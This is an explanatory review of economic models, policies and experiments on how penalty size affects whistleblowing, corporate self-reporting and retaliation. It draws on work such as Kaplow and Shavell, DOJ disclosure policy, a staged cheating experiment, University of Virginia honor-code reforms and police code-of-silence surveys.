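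Arce's formula for the share who watch is less sensitive to mistakes about reporters, because their motives don't enter it. But it depends heavily on the assumption that all workers would violate if the odds were good enough. Suppose nine in ten never would. Even if the remaining tenth all violate, the violation rate stays below the 25% at which watching becomes worthwhile in the example. Nobody watches, so changing the penalty within the range 1 to 4 doesn't affect reports. This may describe many honest workplaces better than the mixed equilibrium does.

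In his model, a monitor who watches also sees the violation, has convincing evidence and can be sure the penalty will follow. But in Ercole's model, managers may reject an insider's report and punish the insider for making it.

Suppose we add that risk to Arce's example, so that managers reject half of all reports and a rejected reporter loses 3 points where a successful one gains 3. The average hero's payoff drops from 3 to 0, and the violation rate rises from 25% to 40%. Violators also get away with half of the violations that colleagues report, so with a penalty of 4 it takes 40% of monitors, instead of 20%, to keep them in check. But a fifth of violations still end in punishment, and with a penalty of 1, half still do. So in this game, a larger penalty still means a smaller chance of being punished even when proof is doubtful, provided enough people are available to watch.

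In Heyes and Kapur's model, weak evidence should discourage all employees from reporting except those who only want a clear conscience, much as a regulator that ignores some tips would.

Repeated dealings are harder to account for. A regulator that deals with an employee only once loses nothing beyond the tip itself by ignoring a free tip. But Bigus and Momsen report evidence that employees who get no response become less willing to report again, or take their next complaint outside. Ignoring a tip now may therefore mean missing a better one later, which further weakens the case for selective pursuit.

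People in Arce's organisation learn over many encounters, but each is with a random colleague, so nobody owes a colleague a favour or holds a grudge. In a permanent team, people can strike bargains. If an unreported violation harms the onlooker less than it benefits the violator (x below e), two colleagues who both cheat and both look away do better than two who both obey. Each then has evidence against the other, and the heavier the penalty, the more each would lose if they reported the other and were reported in return. A lighter penalty would weaken this deterrent to reporting, but only for insiders who had themselves done something wrong.

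Innocent colleagues also consider the future. In Ercole's model, those who back a report that managers then reject lose the effort they put in and suffer further harm for having taken sides. Those who abandon the insider gain immediately, while any harm they suffer for it comes later and counts for less. Colleagues who expect to leave soon, or who doubt that the truth will come out, therefore have little reason to give up the immediate gain, whatever the penalty for the original wrong.

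## Does cutting the penalty after harm has come to light bring out more reports?

Cutting the penalty after harm has come to light can bring out more reports, but mostly from the people who caused the harm, and it works best if they knew beforehand that the penalty would be cut. Nearly all the theory is about self-reporting, so it applies only partly to innocent bystanders.

### Letting offenders pay the expected penalty

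The basic result comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, an authority examines people at random and fines those who have committed a harmful act. Suppose the fine is 100 points and the authority examines one person in five, so an offender who keeps quiet loses 20 points on average. Kaplow and Shavell would fine anyone who confesses 20 points and skip the examination. Confessing is then no worse than keeping quiet, and the act is no more attractive than before, because the offender still loses 20 points. A fine of 19 would make confessing slightly better than keeping quiet.

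The offer makes enforcement cheaper. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 people commit the act. Without the offer, the authority examines 200 people, catches about 60 offenders and collects 6,000 points in fines. With the offer, all 300 offenders confess and pay the same 6,000 between them, and the authority examines only a fifth of the other 700, or 140 people. None of the 140 will be guilty, but the examinations have to continue because nobody would confess without them. The fine for keeping quiet also stays as high as possible, for the reason Becker gave.

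In practice, many offenders keep quiet. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discounts may be too small, or that offenders may underestimate the risk or not realise that they broke a rule. Some know that their chance of getting caught is unusually low. Someone with a 5% chance of a 100-point fine won't pay 20 to avoid it, while someone with a 50% chance saves 30 on average by confessing. Offering everyone the same reduced fine therefore attracts the people the authority was most likely to catch anyway, and it weakens deterrence for them.

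### When the offender is an employee

Angelucci and Han (2015), in *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, apply this idea to companies, where the authority can cut the corporate sanction and the individual sanction separately. Each company in their model has one employee, who can gain by doing something that makes an accident more likely, such as skipping safety checks. Events happen in this order:

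1. The authority announces the penalties, including the reduced ones for cases that an employee reports.
2. The company writes the employee's contract, which can include a bonus for avoiding accidents or a promise to cover any fine.
3. The employee follows the safety rules or breaks them.
4. An employee who broke the rules can report it to the authority.
5. Accidents happen, and the authority audits some of the companies that had one, chosen at random, unless the employee has already reported.

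Suppose an accident has an 80% chance of happening if the employee breaks the rules and a 20% chance otherwise. The authority audits half of the companies that have accidents, and if there was a violation, the audit proves it half the time. A violation therefore has a 20% chance of being punished (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). When a violation is punished, the company loses 400 points and the employee loses 100. The company also loses 100 points for every accident, whether or not anyone is punished.

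A company that tolerates violations loses an average of 80 points in fines and 60 in extra accidents. It can prevent violations with a bonus for avoiding accidents, but the bonus has to be larger when the employee gains more from breaking the rules. With these numbers, prevention is worth the cost if the employee's gain is 125 or less.

The best policy in the model, for employees who are indifferent to risk, fines the company 100 points when its employee reports and fines the employee nothing. The company accepts this even though its own expected fine is only 80 if everyone keeps quiet. An employee who can confess without being fined won't risk a fine of 100 unless the company promises to pay it, which costs the company 20 on average. Silence therefore also costs the company 100, and Angelucci and Han assume that a company lets the employee report when it has nothing to lose by it.

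Tolerating violations now costs the company 160 instead of 140. The amnesty also makes breaking the rules more tempting, so some companies have to pay larger bonuses. But companies close to giving up on prevention already offer large bonuses, which an employee who confessed would lose. Prevention costs them the same as before, so more of them choose it. Angelucci and Han also explain that the company's amnesty should be only partial, because a company that paid nothing after a report would have little reason to prevent violations, as the table shows.

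| Policy | Company's cost of tolerating a violation | Company prevents violations if the employee's gain is at most |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction for reporting | 140 | 125 |
| Full amnesty for company and employee | 60 | 60 |
| Company pays 100, employee pays nothing | 160 | 140 |

The case for full amnesty for employees is less certain if they dislike risk. Angelucci and Han prove that cutting the penalty to just below its expected level still strengthens deterrence, but how much further to cut it depends on employees' attitude to risk. They also consider companies that monitor employees and report them. In that case, the company should get a partial reduction and the employee should face the full penalty. In many existing programmes, by contrast, a company's disclosure also protects its guilty employees.

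The model is limited here because the employee who reports is the wrongdoer, not an innocent colleague, and the report comes before any accident.

Kaplow and Shavell show that their result also holds when offenders report only after the act has caused harm. In the example, the chance of punishment rises from 20% to 25% once an accident has happened, so the combined expected penalty rises from 100 to 125. If the company pays 125 when it reports after an accident, and four in five violations lead to an accident, a violation still costs it 100 on average. Deterrence is unchanged if companies know from the start what they will pay for reporting, but the reports come too late to prevent the accident.

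### More leniency can mean less crime, then more

A company may not know that anyone has broken the law. In *A Model of Corporate Self-Policing and Self-Reporting* (Iwasaki 2019), the wrongdoer is a manager who owns shares in the company, and the board has to investigate to learn of the crime. If the board discloses it, the company pays a reduced penalty and prosecutors may charge the manager. Iwasaki finds that lowering the company's penalty within a certain range first reduces crime and then increases it.

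He explains in *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that the manager can suffer in two ways. Prosecutors may punish her directly, though they often fail to prove a case against a senior executive. She also loses money when a corporate fine lowers the value of her shares. A lighter corporate sanction makes disclosure more likely, which increases both risks, but it also reduces the loss on her shares.

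Suppose the ordinary corporate penalty is 100 points and the manager owns 10% of the company. When a crime comes to light, she loses another 4 points on average through prosecution. The authorities find 20% of crimes on their own, and a board that investigates brings 60% to light.

| Company's penalty if it discloses | Chance that the crime comes to light | Manager's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
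| 100 | 20% | 0.2 × (10 + 4) = 2.8 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.2 × (10 + 4) = 2.8 |
| 15 | 60% | 0.6 × (1.5 + 4) = 3.3 |
| 0 | 60% | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |

Cutting the penalty to 50 has no effect, because the company would rather take a one-in-five chance of losing 100. If the penalty is cut to 15, the board investigates and the manager has more to fear than before. If it is cut to zero, the board still investigates, but the manager's shares are safe and she has less to fear than if there had been no leniency.

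Boards often learn of crimes from employees. A board that gains from disclosure has more reason to listen, so a moderate cut in the penalty probably makes an internal report more likely to succeed. The employee still has to get past a manager who faces prosecution.

### Rewarding whoever confesses first

When several people commit a crime together, each can expose the others. Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, study policies in which the first offender to confess pays less than the second. Suppose two colleagues each face a fine of 100, with a 20% chance of conviction if both keep quiet. If one confesses, the chance for the other rises to 60%. The first to confess pays 15 and the second pays 95, and a coin toss decides the order if they confess together. Each colleague's expected loss is then:

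| | Other keeps quiet | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 20 | 60 |
| Confess | 15 | 55 |

Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess immediately and lose 55 on average. If they could trust each other to stay silent, they would lose only 20. A crime that earns each 40 is therefore worth committing without the discounts but not with them. Leniency strengthens deterrence here, whereas in Kaplow and Shavell's model of a lone offender it mainly saves money.

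Smaller discounts rely on offenders distrusting each other. If the first to confess pays 25 and the second pays 80, each offender does better to keep quiet when the other keeps quiet, but to confess when the other confesses. An offender who thinks the other is equally likely to do either loses slightly less on average by confessing.

Landeo and Spier describe a 2014 insider-trading case with a similar pattern. Christopher Saridakis, an executive who had tipped off family and friends about a takeover, paid twice the profits they made and went to prison. A participant who helped the prosecution paid half of his profits, and another who cooperated early paid no penalty.

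An innocent colleague has nothing to confess, but she can make the offenders more likely to confess. If they suspect that she will talk, silence becomes riskier and a smaller cut in the penalty is enough to persuade them.

### What a surprise cut can still change

In these models, offenders know about the reduced penalty before they decide whether to break the law. A cut that the authorities announce only after the harm can still produce confessions. An offender with a 20% chance of losing 100 will accept a sudden offer to confess and lose 15 as readily as an offer that has stood for years.

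The effect is different for bystanders, such as the loyal insider, who reports if the penalty is below 75, and the insider who wants punishment, who reports if it is above 80. If the loyal insider kept quiet last year because the penalty was 100, cutting it to 40 today would be too late for her to prevent the harm.

She may still report now, but only if there is harm left to stop. If the harm is complete, aH in the earlier formula falls from 40 to zero, and her gain from reporting becomes −5 − 0.2S, which is negative even if the penalty, S, is zero. Public harm may also make a report easier to prove, so the table shows what happens if q, the chance that a report leads to a penalty, rises from 50% to 90%.

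| After the harm | Loyal insider reports if the penalty is | Insider who wants punishment reports if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Harm complete, q = 50% | never reports | above 80 |
| Harm complete, q = 90% | never reports | above 33 |
| Harm continuing, q = 50% | below 75 | above 80 |
| Harm continuing, q = 90% | below 111 | above 33 |

Cutting the penalty from 100 to 40 gets her to report only if the harm is continuing and the report might well fail. In that case, the cut also stops him from reporting. If the harm is continuing and easy to prove, both of them report at either penalty. If the harm is complete, the cut produces no new reports and may stop him from reporting.

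If regulators are known to cut penalties only after harm, they also reward waiting. An offender who would pay 100 for confessing before an accident and 50 for confessing afterwards has a reason to stay silent, hope that no accident happens, and confess only if one does. The discount for early disclosure therefore needs to be larger than the discount for confessing after harm.

### Keeping the promise

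Angelucci and Han, like Landeo and Spier, first assume that the authority announces a policy and sticks to it. Real authorities have reasons to change the policy once they know about the harm, and offenders can foresee this.

An authority may be tempted to break its promise of leniency once it has a confession. Suppose offenders face a 20% chance of a 100-point fine, and the authority offers to cut the fine to 20 points if they confess. If they think there is a 20% chance that it will impose the full fine anyway, they expect to lose 36 points by confessing and 20 by staying silent, so they keep quiet. Even if it promised to waive the whole fine, the same doubt would leave them expecting to lose 20 points either way.

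After an accident, a regulator may instead be tempted to go easy on a company that didn't disclose, settling for half the fine to get information quickly or to save jobs. Once companies anticipate this, the fine they expect for staying silent falls from 20 to 10. That weakens deterrence, and no company will pay 20 to confess. A regulator that wants disclosures therefore has to keep its ordinary penalties credible, which means refusing some settlements that look sensible individually.

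### When the harm is public but its cause is not

Sometimes everyone knows that harm has happened but not who or what caused it. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a confession is especially valuable in these cases because it ends the search, whereas one confession doesn't clear anybody else when the authority is examining people at random.

They recommend a large discount when investigators have little evidence and a small one when they have a lot, because a fixed discount would encourage people to wait. Suppose the full fine is 100 and investigators have a one-in-four chance of finding evidence. If they find it, the chance of conviction is 80%; otherwise it is zero. The overall chance of conviction is 20%, so the fine for confessing at the start should be 20. If that offer never changes, the offender can wait and confess only if the evidence turns up, paying 5 on average. If the fine for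 confessing rises to 80 when the evidence turns up, an offender who waits pays 20 on average and gains nothing by the delay.

An innocent insider may also know the cause. Investigators are already looking for it, and if the same fault could hurt someone else, she can also still prevent harm. This puts her in the last row of the table, where the size of the penalty matters least.

### The US Justice Department's policy

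In March 2026 the US Department of Justice announced its first department-wide disclosure policy for corporate crime, which excludes antitrust cases. A company that discloses wrongdoing gets a lighter penalty, and prosecutors use the information to pursue guilty individuals. The policy also covers AI companies, and in December the department issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge their compliance programmes, according to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026).

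According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the Justice Department will decline to prosecute a company that discloses voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, if there are no aggravating circumstances. A company that narrowly misses these conditions can usually get an agreement not to prosecute and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the sentencing range. The department announced the first such "near-miss" case in October 2026. In that case, Extreme Networks agreed to pay about $976,000 over sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer, according to National Law Review's *The DOJ's First "Near-Miss" Resolution*.

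Disclosure normally counts as voluntary only if the department doesn't already know of the misconduct and the company faces no imminent threat of exposure. An employee's internal report could easily create such a threat, so the policy makes an exception if the company discloses "as soon as reasonably practicable but no later than 120 days" after the report. The law firm Davis Polk notes that this exception can also apply when a whistleblower has gone to the department. The 120-day limit dates from 2024, and the March 2026 policy added the requirement to disclose sooner where practicable.

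As well as starting the clock, the employee's report can change whether the company is better off reporting itself. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies come to light. If the chance of exposure is one in three, a company is better off keeping quiet than reporting itself and paying half the fine, but it is better off reporting itself if it would pay only a quarter. If an internal report raises the chance to 60%, because the employee may go to the authorities next, the company is better off reporting itself even if it pays half the fine.

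The department has tried to make its promise believable. Farrell and Rybarczyk, in *Once You've Decided To Self-Disclose, Here's How To Do It Right*, note that earlier policies offered only a "presumption" that the department would not prosecute, while the current one says that it "will" decline. The department must also publish its decisions not to prosecute and the reasons for them. But disclosure doesn't protect a company from the department's civil lawyers, the SEC, state attorneys general or private lawsuits, so the company may still decide that it would pay less by staying silent.

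Admati and colleagues doubt that such discounts reduce harm. In their model, shareholders design managers' pay to maximise profit, and deep discounts can make misconduct more profitable and so more common. The department's policy limits this by making companies that escape prosecution give up their gains and compensate victims. Giving up the gains would not be enough by itself, because a company that earns 50 points from a crime and has to disclose it and return the money 40% of the time still makes 30 on average. The rest of the deterrence has to come from compensation, lawsuits and the threat of prosecution for individual managers.

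The policy gives employees mixed reasons to report internally. The company has a deadline and something to gain by acting, so it is more likely to follow up on a report, and a loyal employee can hope that the company will avoid prosecution. But an employee who wants the company punished has less reason to report, and one who wants to protect a friend may have more to fear, because prosecutors are looking for individuals to charge.

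Guilty employees don't share the company's protection, which fits Angelucci and Han's advice for cases that the company itself uncovers. They recommend much more generous treatment for employees who confess, and the Justice Department may be moving in that direction. In October 2026, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's New Fraud Division Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive* (2026), the leaders of the department's new Fraud Division were told to design incentives for whistleblowers, including those who took part in the crime.

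## What happened when the penalty was actually varied?

Few experiments have varied the penalty for a wrong to see how it affects reporting by witnesses. Harsher punishment discouraged reports in one such experiment and encouraged them in another. Records from a university and surveys of police officers help explain the difference, although nobody set those penalties at random. All of this evidence concerns penalties on individuals, so it reveals little about how insiders respond to a fine on their employer.

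### Cheating in front of witnesses

In *Honor Among Students*, a master's thesis in psychology at the University of Virginia, Clayton (2024) staged cheating to see whether witnesses would report it. Participants memorised a passage of literature and then took a quiz on it, under instructions that announced a low, medium or severe punishment for cheating. While they worked, a student secretly helping with the study cheated openly on a phone. Participants reported the cheating to an authority more often when the announced punishment was the lowest than when it was the most severe.

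The accomplice cheated the same way under every announced punishment, so only the penalty varied. The witnesses had no part in the cheating, so they resemble innocent insiders more than the confessing offenders in most of the theory do.

The result is consistent with witnesses caring more about sparing the cheat than about seeing the cheat punished (k larger than v in the earlier formula). Doubt about guilt is a less likely explanation because the cheating was blatant. But a severe punishment may also have made accusing someone feel more awkward, and Clayton recommends further research on motives.

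The stakes were low for the witnesses, who could report a stranger over a quiz without risking a job or a friendship. They may also have been unusually alert to the idea that punishment for cheating can go too far if, as seems likely, they came from the university. Until 2022, its rules required expulsion for any student guilty of lying, cheating or stealing, according to The Cavalier Daily's *Three semesters later* (2024).

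### A penalty too weak to be worth a report

The experiment in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* measured both reporting and misconduct. The researchers put 354 students in Jena and Munich into groups of three for ten rounds. Each round, every student chose between a safe option worth 100 points and a risky one worth 150. Each risky choice added a 0.3% chance that the whole group would lose all its earnings at the end. The risky option represents misconduct that earns one employee a bonus but could ruin the company. Group members then saw what the others had chosen.

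In some groups, a member could pay 10 points to report a colleague who had taken the risk, and the colleague then had a 50% chance of losing the 50-point bonus. Other groups had no reporting system, and risk-takers either always kept the bonus or lost it half the time. The researchers later tested another 60 people under a tougher system in which a report always cut the colleague's earnings for the round to 25 points.

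| Version | Risky choices, as a share of all choices | Share of risky choices that someone reported |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting, bonus always kept | 42% | – |
| No reporting, bonus lost half the time | 30% | – |
| Reporting, bonus lost half the time | 56% | 11% |
| Reporting, earnings always cut to 25 | 7% | 43% |

The tougher system quadrupled the share of violations that someone reported, and misconduct became rare. The weak system seems to have made misconduct more common than having no system at all, although chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 20 tries. The researchers suggest that people who face a small penalty for misconduct may feel entitled to it if they are willing to accept the penalty. Reports under the weak system also did almost nothing to stop repeat misconduct. Of the risk-takers whom a colleague had reported, 81% took the risk again in the next round,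 compared with 84% of those whom nobody had reported.

Participants were four times as likely to report a given violation with the tough system as with the weak one, but they made fewer reports overall, about 0.3 per participant over the ten rounds compared with 0.6. A company that only counted reports might have wrongly concluded that its staff had become less willing to report.

The tougher system made the penalty both larger and certain, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of severity. Under the weak system, a reported wrongdoer had a 50% chance of losing 50 points, an average loss of 25. Under the tough system, the average loss was 125. Certainty alone would have doubled the average loss, and the larger penalty alone would have multiplied it by 2.5. The researchers wanted to test a "zero tolerance" policy, which combines both changes, and they leave separating the two to later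 research.

The two systems also differed in how many witnesses were innocent. Under the weak system, people took the risk more often than not, so many of those who saw a violation had just committed one themselves and may have felt awkward about reporting it. Almost every witness under the tough system was innocent, which may explain some of the increase in reporting. Clayton's design avoids this problem by using an accomplice.

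Both penalties were also small in absolute terms. A point was worth one euro cent, so even the tough penalty cost the wrongdoer only €1.25. The weak one left a reported colleague with at least 100 points, as much as someone who had followed the rules. This is good evidence that people rarely report when the wrongdoer has almost nothing to lose, but we can learn little from it about penalties that could end a career.

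Some features of the game favoured heavier penalties. Reports were anonymous, so heavier penalties could not provoke retaliation. Each risky choice endangered the witnesses' own earnings, so they probably wanted to punish more than Clayton's bystanders did. A report also could not undo a risk that a colleague had already taken, which some participants gave as a reason for not reporting. In the formula, H was therefore close to zero except for the chance of preventing later violations, much as it is for an insider who reports after the harm is complete.

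### When the wrong is more serious

Other research has varied the seriousness of the wrongdoing instead of the penalty. Wise, Barnett and Brown (1997), in *Consequence Seriousness, Gender, and Intentions to Blow the Whistle*, asked 128 business students to imagine being a night-shift foreman at a flour mill. The mill was running a new process at night, when outsiders were less likely to notice that it gave off too much dust. Half of the students read that the dust was a minor irritant, and the other half that it could cause serious lung disease.

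On a nine-point scale, the students' intention to report the mill to the authorities averaged 5.84 for the irritant and 6.63 for the lung disease. Men averaged 5.36 and women 6.89, a difference about twice as large. The experiment did not vary what would happen to the mill or its managers, so it supports only the part of the formula about stopping harm, aH. Support for that part is mixed, since Wise and colleagues also describe studies that found no link between the seriousness of a wrong and reporting.

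A severe punishment may suggest to witnesses that the authorities consider the wrong serious, which should encourage reports. If participants in Clayton's experiment took it that way, their reluctance to expose someone to severe punishment outweighed that encouragement.

### After Virginia gave up automatic expulsion

The University of Virginia has also changed its penalties. In March 2022, according to Virginia Magazine's *Leave But Come Back*, students voted to replace expulsion with a two-semester suspension as the only penalty for lying, cheating or stealing. A year later they voted for a range of penalties, which took effect in July 2023. Guilty students may now have to attend a seven-week ethics seminar, write an apology or do volunteer work. *Honor Vote Restores Expulsion Option in New Multi-Sanction System* (Kelly, 2023) reports that the same vote brought back expulsion as an option.

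Professors had hesitated to report minor offences when every guilty verdict led to suspension or expulsion, according to The Cavalier Daily, the student newspaper. By late 2024, the student committee that runs the system had used the seminar in at least 18 cases that would previously have ended in suspension. If professors and students dislike removing people from the university over a homework assignment, the lighter penalty should have led to more reports.

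| Period | Penalty for a guilty student | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Eight semesters up to 2021 | Expulsion | About 34 offences per semester |
| Mid-December 2022 to mid-May 2023 | Two-semester suspension | 12 |
| 2025–26 academic year | Anything from a seminar to expulsion | 101 in the year |

The Cavalier Daily published the earliest figures in 2021, the count of 12 reports in May 2023, and the latest total in *Honor Committee releases case summaries* (2026). The committee's chair says reports have risen in every committee term since July 2023.

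The size of the increase depends on the starting point. Twelve reports in five months is a rate of fewer than 30 a year, so 101 is more than three times as many. But it is less than 50% above the older average of about 69 a year. The twelve reports also came after suspension had already replaced expulsion, so the first cut in the penalty was not followed by an obvious rise in reports. However, one semester is limited evidence, and some professors may have waited for the new system before reporting anyone.

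Reports may also have increased because cheating became more common, as chatbots that can write essays spread during the same years. A single course can also distort the total. In one case, described in Virginia Magazine's *Honor Up Close*, a professor reported 37 students, more than a third of the 2025–26 total. Students and faculty both file reports, as Aziz (2023), then the committee's chair, explained, so we can't tell from the total whether students became more willing to report one another.

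Even if the reform did encourage reports, lighter penalties may not be the only reason. The reform made penalties lighter for small offences but, compared with the year before, heavier for the worst ones. That gives more reason to report both to professors who think suspension is too harsh for a copied homework answer and to those who think it is too light for a stolen exam.

### Police officers and discipline that seems unfair

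Police officers have an unusually strong tradition of not reporting one another, known as the code of silence. *A Cross-Cultural Study of Police Corruption* (Kutnjak Ivkovich and Klockars, 1995) described how police leaders disagreed about discipline. Some wanted a reputation for fairness, so that officers would feel less need to protect each other. Others wanted to be feared, so that officers would find it too risky to keep a colleague's secrets. Nobody had systematic evidence for either view at the time, but Kutnjak Ivkovich and Klockars suspected that punitive management strengthens the code.

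Researchers have since asked officers in several countries about imaginary cases of misconduct by a colleague. For each case, the officers say whether they would report the colleague. They also choose the discipline the case deserves and the discipline they expect their agency to impose, on a scale from nothing to dismissal. If officers expect heavier discipline than they think the case deserves, the researchers infer that they see it as too harsh.

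Kutnjak Ivković, Maskály and colleagues surveyed 148 officers in one American city about 12 such cases (*Police Code of Silence in Times of Change*, 2022). The table shows the share of officers willing to report, grouped by what they thought of the expected discipline.

| Misconduct | Too harsh | Fair | Too lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting free gifts | 34% | 33% | 47% |
| Stealing from a burglary scene | 61% | 91% | 84% |
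| Errands for a supervisor | 38% | 52% | 48% |
| Shooting an unarmed suspect in the back | 95% | 95% | 83% |
| Verbally abusing a citizen | 28% | 50% | 48% |
| Supervisor failing to stop a beating | 74% | 84% | 81% |
| Covering up a colleague's drunk-driving crash | 28% | 54% | 57% |
| Falsely calling in sick | 14% | 31% | 39% |
| Claiming false overtime | 49% | 68% | 51% |
| Telling sexist jokes | 51% | 69% | 75% |
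| Yelling at coworkers | 10% | 14% | 31% |
| Spreading false rumours about a coworker | 40% | 43% | 37% |
| Average of the 12 cases | 43% | 57% | 57% |

On average, officers who thought the discipline too harsh were 14 points less willing to report than those who thought it fair. Officers who thought it too lenient were just as willing as those who thought it fair. False overtime is the clearest case in which leniency seems to have discouraged officers from reporting. Willingness to report varied much more between cases than between these groups, which suggests that the type of misconduct matters more than the perceived fairness of the discipline.

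Other surveys mostly agree about harsh discipline. Ivković, Peacock and Haberfeld (2016), in *Does discipline fairness matter for the police code of silence?*, surveyed 604 officers from 11 American agencies. They found more silence when officers considered the discipline too harsh, but no difference between discipline seen as fair and as too lenient. Kang, Kutnjak Ivkovich and Jung (2022), in *A reexamination of the code of silence and disciplinary fairness*, found the same pattern for harsh discipline among South Korean officers in 2008 and 2019, with mixed results for lenient discipline. In South Africa and in an early survey in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the code of silence was very strong, officers' opinions of the discipline made no difference, so lighter discipline may do little where almost nobody reports.

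The surveys are closer to a workplace than the experiments are, but they record what officers say they would do in imaginary cases. They also can't show that harsh discipline causes silence. An officer who sees nothing wrong with sexist jokes, for example, will think any punishment for them too harsh and will also have no reason to report them. Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues tried to adjust for how serious each officer considered the misconduct, among other things. In six of the 12 cases, officers who thought the discipline too harsh were still less likely to say they would report the misconduct.

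But there were only 148 officers, and in every case most of them thought the expected discipline was fair, so few thought it too harsh or too lenient. For verbal abuse, the estimated odds of silence were 41 times as high among officers who thought the discipline too harsh. That estimate is so large that it probably rests on a handful of people.

Officers' expectations of their colleagues may matter more than their views of the discipline. In the larger American survey, Kutnjak Ivković, Haberfeld and Peacock, in *A Comparative Perspective on the Code of Silence and the Related Factors*, looked at the beating of a handcuffed suspect. Officers who thought the discipline too harsh had about one seventh of the odds of reporting it. Officers who expected their colleagues to report it had 96 times the odds of those who didn't. Some of that gap may exist only because people assume others think as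 they do. If officers do influence one another, a lighter penalty could increase reporting beyond the officers it persuades directly, because their willingness to report would give others a reason to do the same.

### Does reporting peak at a moderate penalty?

The conflicting results would make sense if reporting followed an inverted U, rising as penalties go from trivial to moderate and falling as they become harsh. Very light penalties would make reporting seem pointless, and very heavy ones would seem unfair. The experiment with the weak reporting system would then be on the rising part of the curve, and Clayton's on the falling part.

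None of these studies tests this idea directly. A direct test would set at least three penalties for the same wrong, from trivial to ruinous, keep the chance of punishment constant and check whether the middle penalty brought the most reports. Clayton used three levels, but the relevant finding is a difference between the lowest and the highest, and an inverted U requires more reporting at the medium level than at either of the others.

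The police survey offers some indirect evidence. Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues also compared officers who expected no discipline, dismissal, or something in between, again allowing for how serious each officer considered the misconduct. Officers who expected no discipline were more inclined to stay silent than the middle group in eight of the 12 cases, while those who expected dismissal were more inclined to do so in only three. Both groups were more inclined to stay silent than the middle group in just two cases, the errands for a supervisor and the false rumours. For falsely calling in sick, officers who expected dismissal were less inclined to stay silent than the middle group.

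Expecting nothing to happen thus seems to discourage reports more reliably than expecting dismissal does. This is consistent with the finding that officers report just as readily when they consider the discipline too lenient, because a reprimand can seem too lenient and still be a consequence. Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues suggest that, for officers who don't find the discipline too harsh, its certainty matters more than its severity. If so, reporting would be low when nothing happens to the wrongdoer, higher and roughly level across penalties that seem light or fair, and lower again when penalties seem excessive.

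The earlier formula doesn't guarantee a hump either. In a workplace with both the loyal insider and the insider who wants punishment, reporting is lowest at penalties between 75 and 80. If the second insider would accept a penalty as low as 30, both would report between 30 and 75, and reporting would peak there instead. Reporting curves in two workplaces could therefore have opposite shapes, and an experiment that combined their results might find no effect.

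## Does a heavier penalty make retaliation more likely?

A heavier penalty gives an employer more to gain by silencing insiders, so in theory it should lead to more retaliation. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, since the experiments on penalties gave the wrongdoer little chance to retaliate. The evidence comes from models and experiments that varied something else, such as legal protection for reporters.

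### When silencing an insider pays

Suppose an insider has complained to her manager and may go to the regulator next. The manager can leave her alone, or dismiss her and cut off her access to the evidence. If he cares only about the company's money, he will retaliate when

fall in the chance of a penalty × penalty for the wrong > cost of retaliating + chance that someone proves the retaliation × penalty for retaliating

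Suppose the penalty for the wrongdoing is 100 points. The company has a 50% chance of paying it if it leaves the insider alone and a 10% chance if it dismisses her, so dismissing her saves 40 points on average. Replacing her costs 10 points, and she has a 50% chance of proving retaliation, which carries a 40-point penalty. Retaliating therefore costs 30 points on average, 10 less than it saves.

| Penalty for the wrong | Penalty for retaliating | Saved by retaliating | Cost of retaliating | Does he retaliate? | Company's expected loss from the wrong |
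|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 40 | 30 | yes | 40 |
| 70 | 40 | 28 | 30 | no | 35 |
| 100 | 64 | 40 | 42 | no | 50 |

Retaliating leaves the manager 2 points worse off whether the penalty for the wrong is cut to 70 or the penalty for retaliating is raised to 64. But the cut weakens deterrence, while the increase strengthens it.

The case for punishing retaliation is weaker when retaliation is hard to prove, as when a manager invents a plausible excuse for a dismissal. If the chance of proof is 5% instead of 50%, the penalty for retaliating has to be 640 to have the same effect. Cutting the penalty for the wrong doesn't require anyone to prove retaliation, but in this case that penalty would have to fall below 30. The company would then expect to lose less than 15 points for the wrong.

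A heavier penalty can also take away the power to retaliate, because a manager who goes to prison can't dismiss anyone. In *Witness Intimidation*, O'Flaherty and Sethi (2010) model a similar tension in criminal cases, where criminals don't know whether a threat will deter a witness and witnesses don't know whether the criminal will carry it out. If testimony becomes more valuable, criminals have more reason to make threats, but the threats are less believable. Threats can still increase enough that fewer criminals are convicted, especially where few witnesses testify even though prosecutors are competent. More valuable testimony differs from a heavier penalty, although both give the criminal more to fear from a witness.

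### Reacting to every report exposes the reporter

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) shows that an authority that responds too sharply to reports can make it easier for a manager to threaten an insider. If the authority inspects a company after every report and never otherwise, an inspection proves that the insider talked. The manager can then threaten to dismiss her if inspectors arrive. If the threat keeps her quiet, there is no inspection, so the wrongdoing stays hidden and he never has to dismiss her.

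The authority can make it harder for the manager to keep to his threat by ignoring some reports and inspecting some companies that nobody has reported. Inspectors will then sometimes arrive even though the insider kept quiet. When that happens, the manager must either dismiss an employee who did as he wanted or show that he won't carry out his threat.

In a simplified example, an inspection always proves the wrongdoing, the manager loses 30 points if he carries out his threat after an inspection, and the authority inspects 20% of companies that nobody has reported. He then loses an average of 6 points by making a threat that succeeds. With a penalty of 100, the threat is worth making if the authority inspects more than 26% of the companies that insiders report. With a penalty of 50, the limit is 32%. The lighter penalty lets the authority inspect more of the reported companies without making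 threats worthwhile, but the expected penalty at the limit falls from 26 points to 16.

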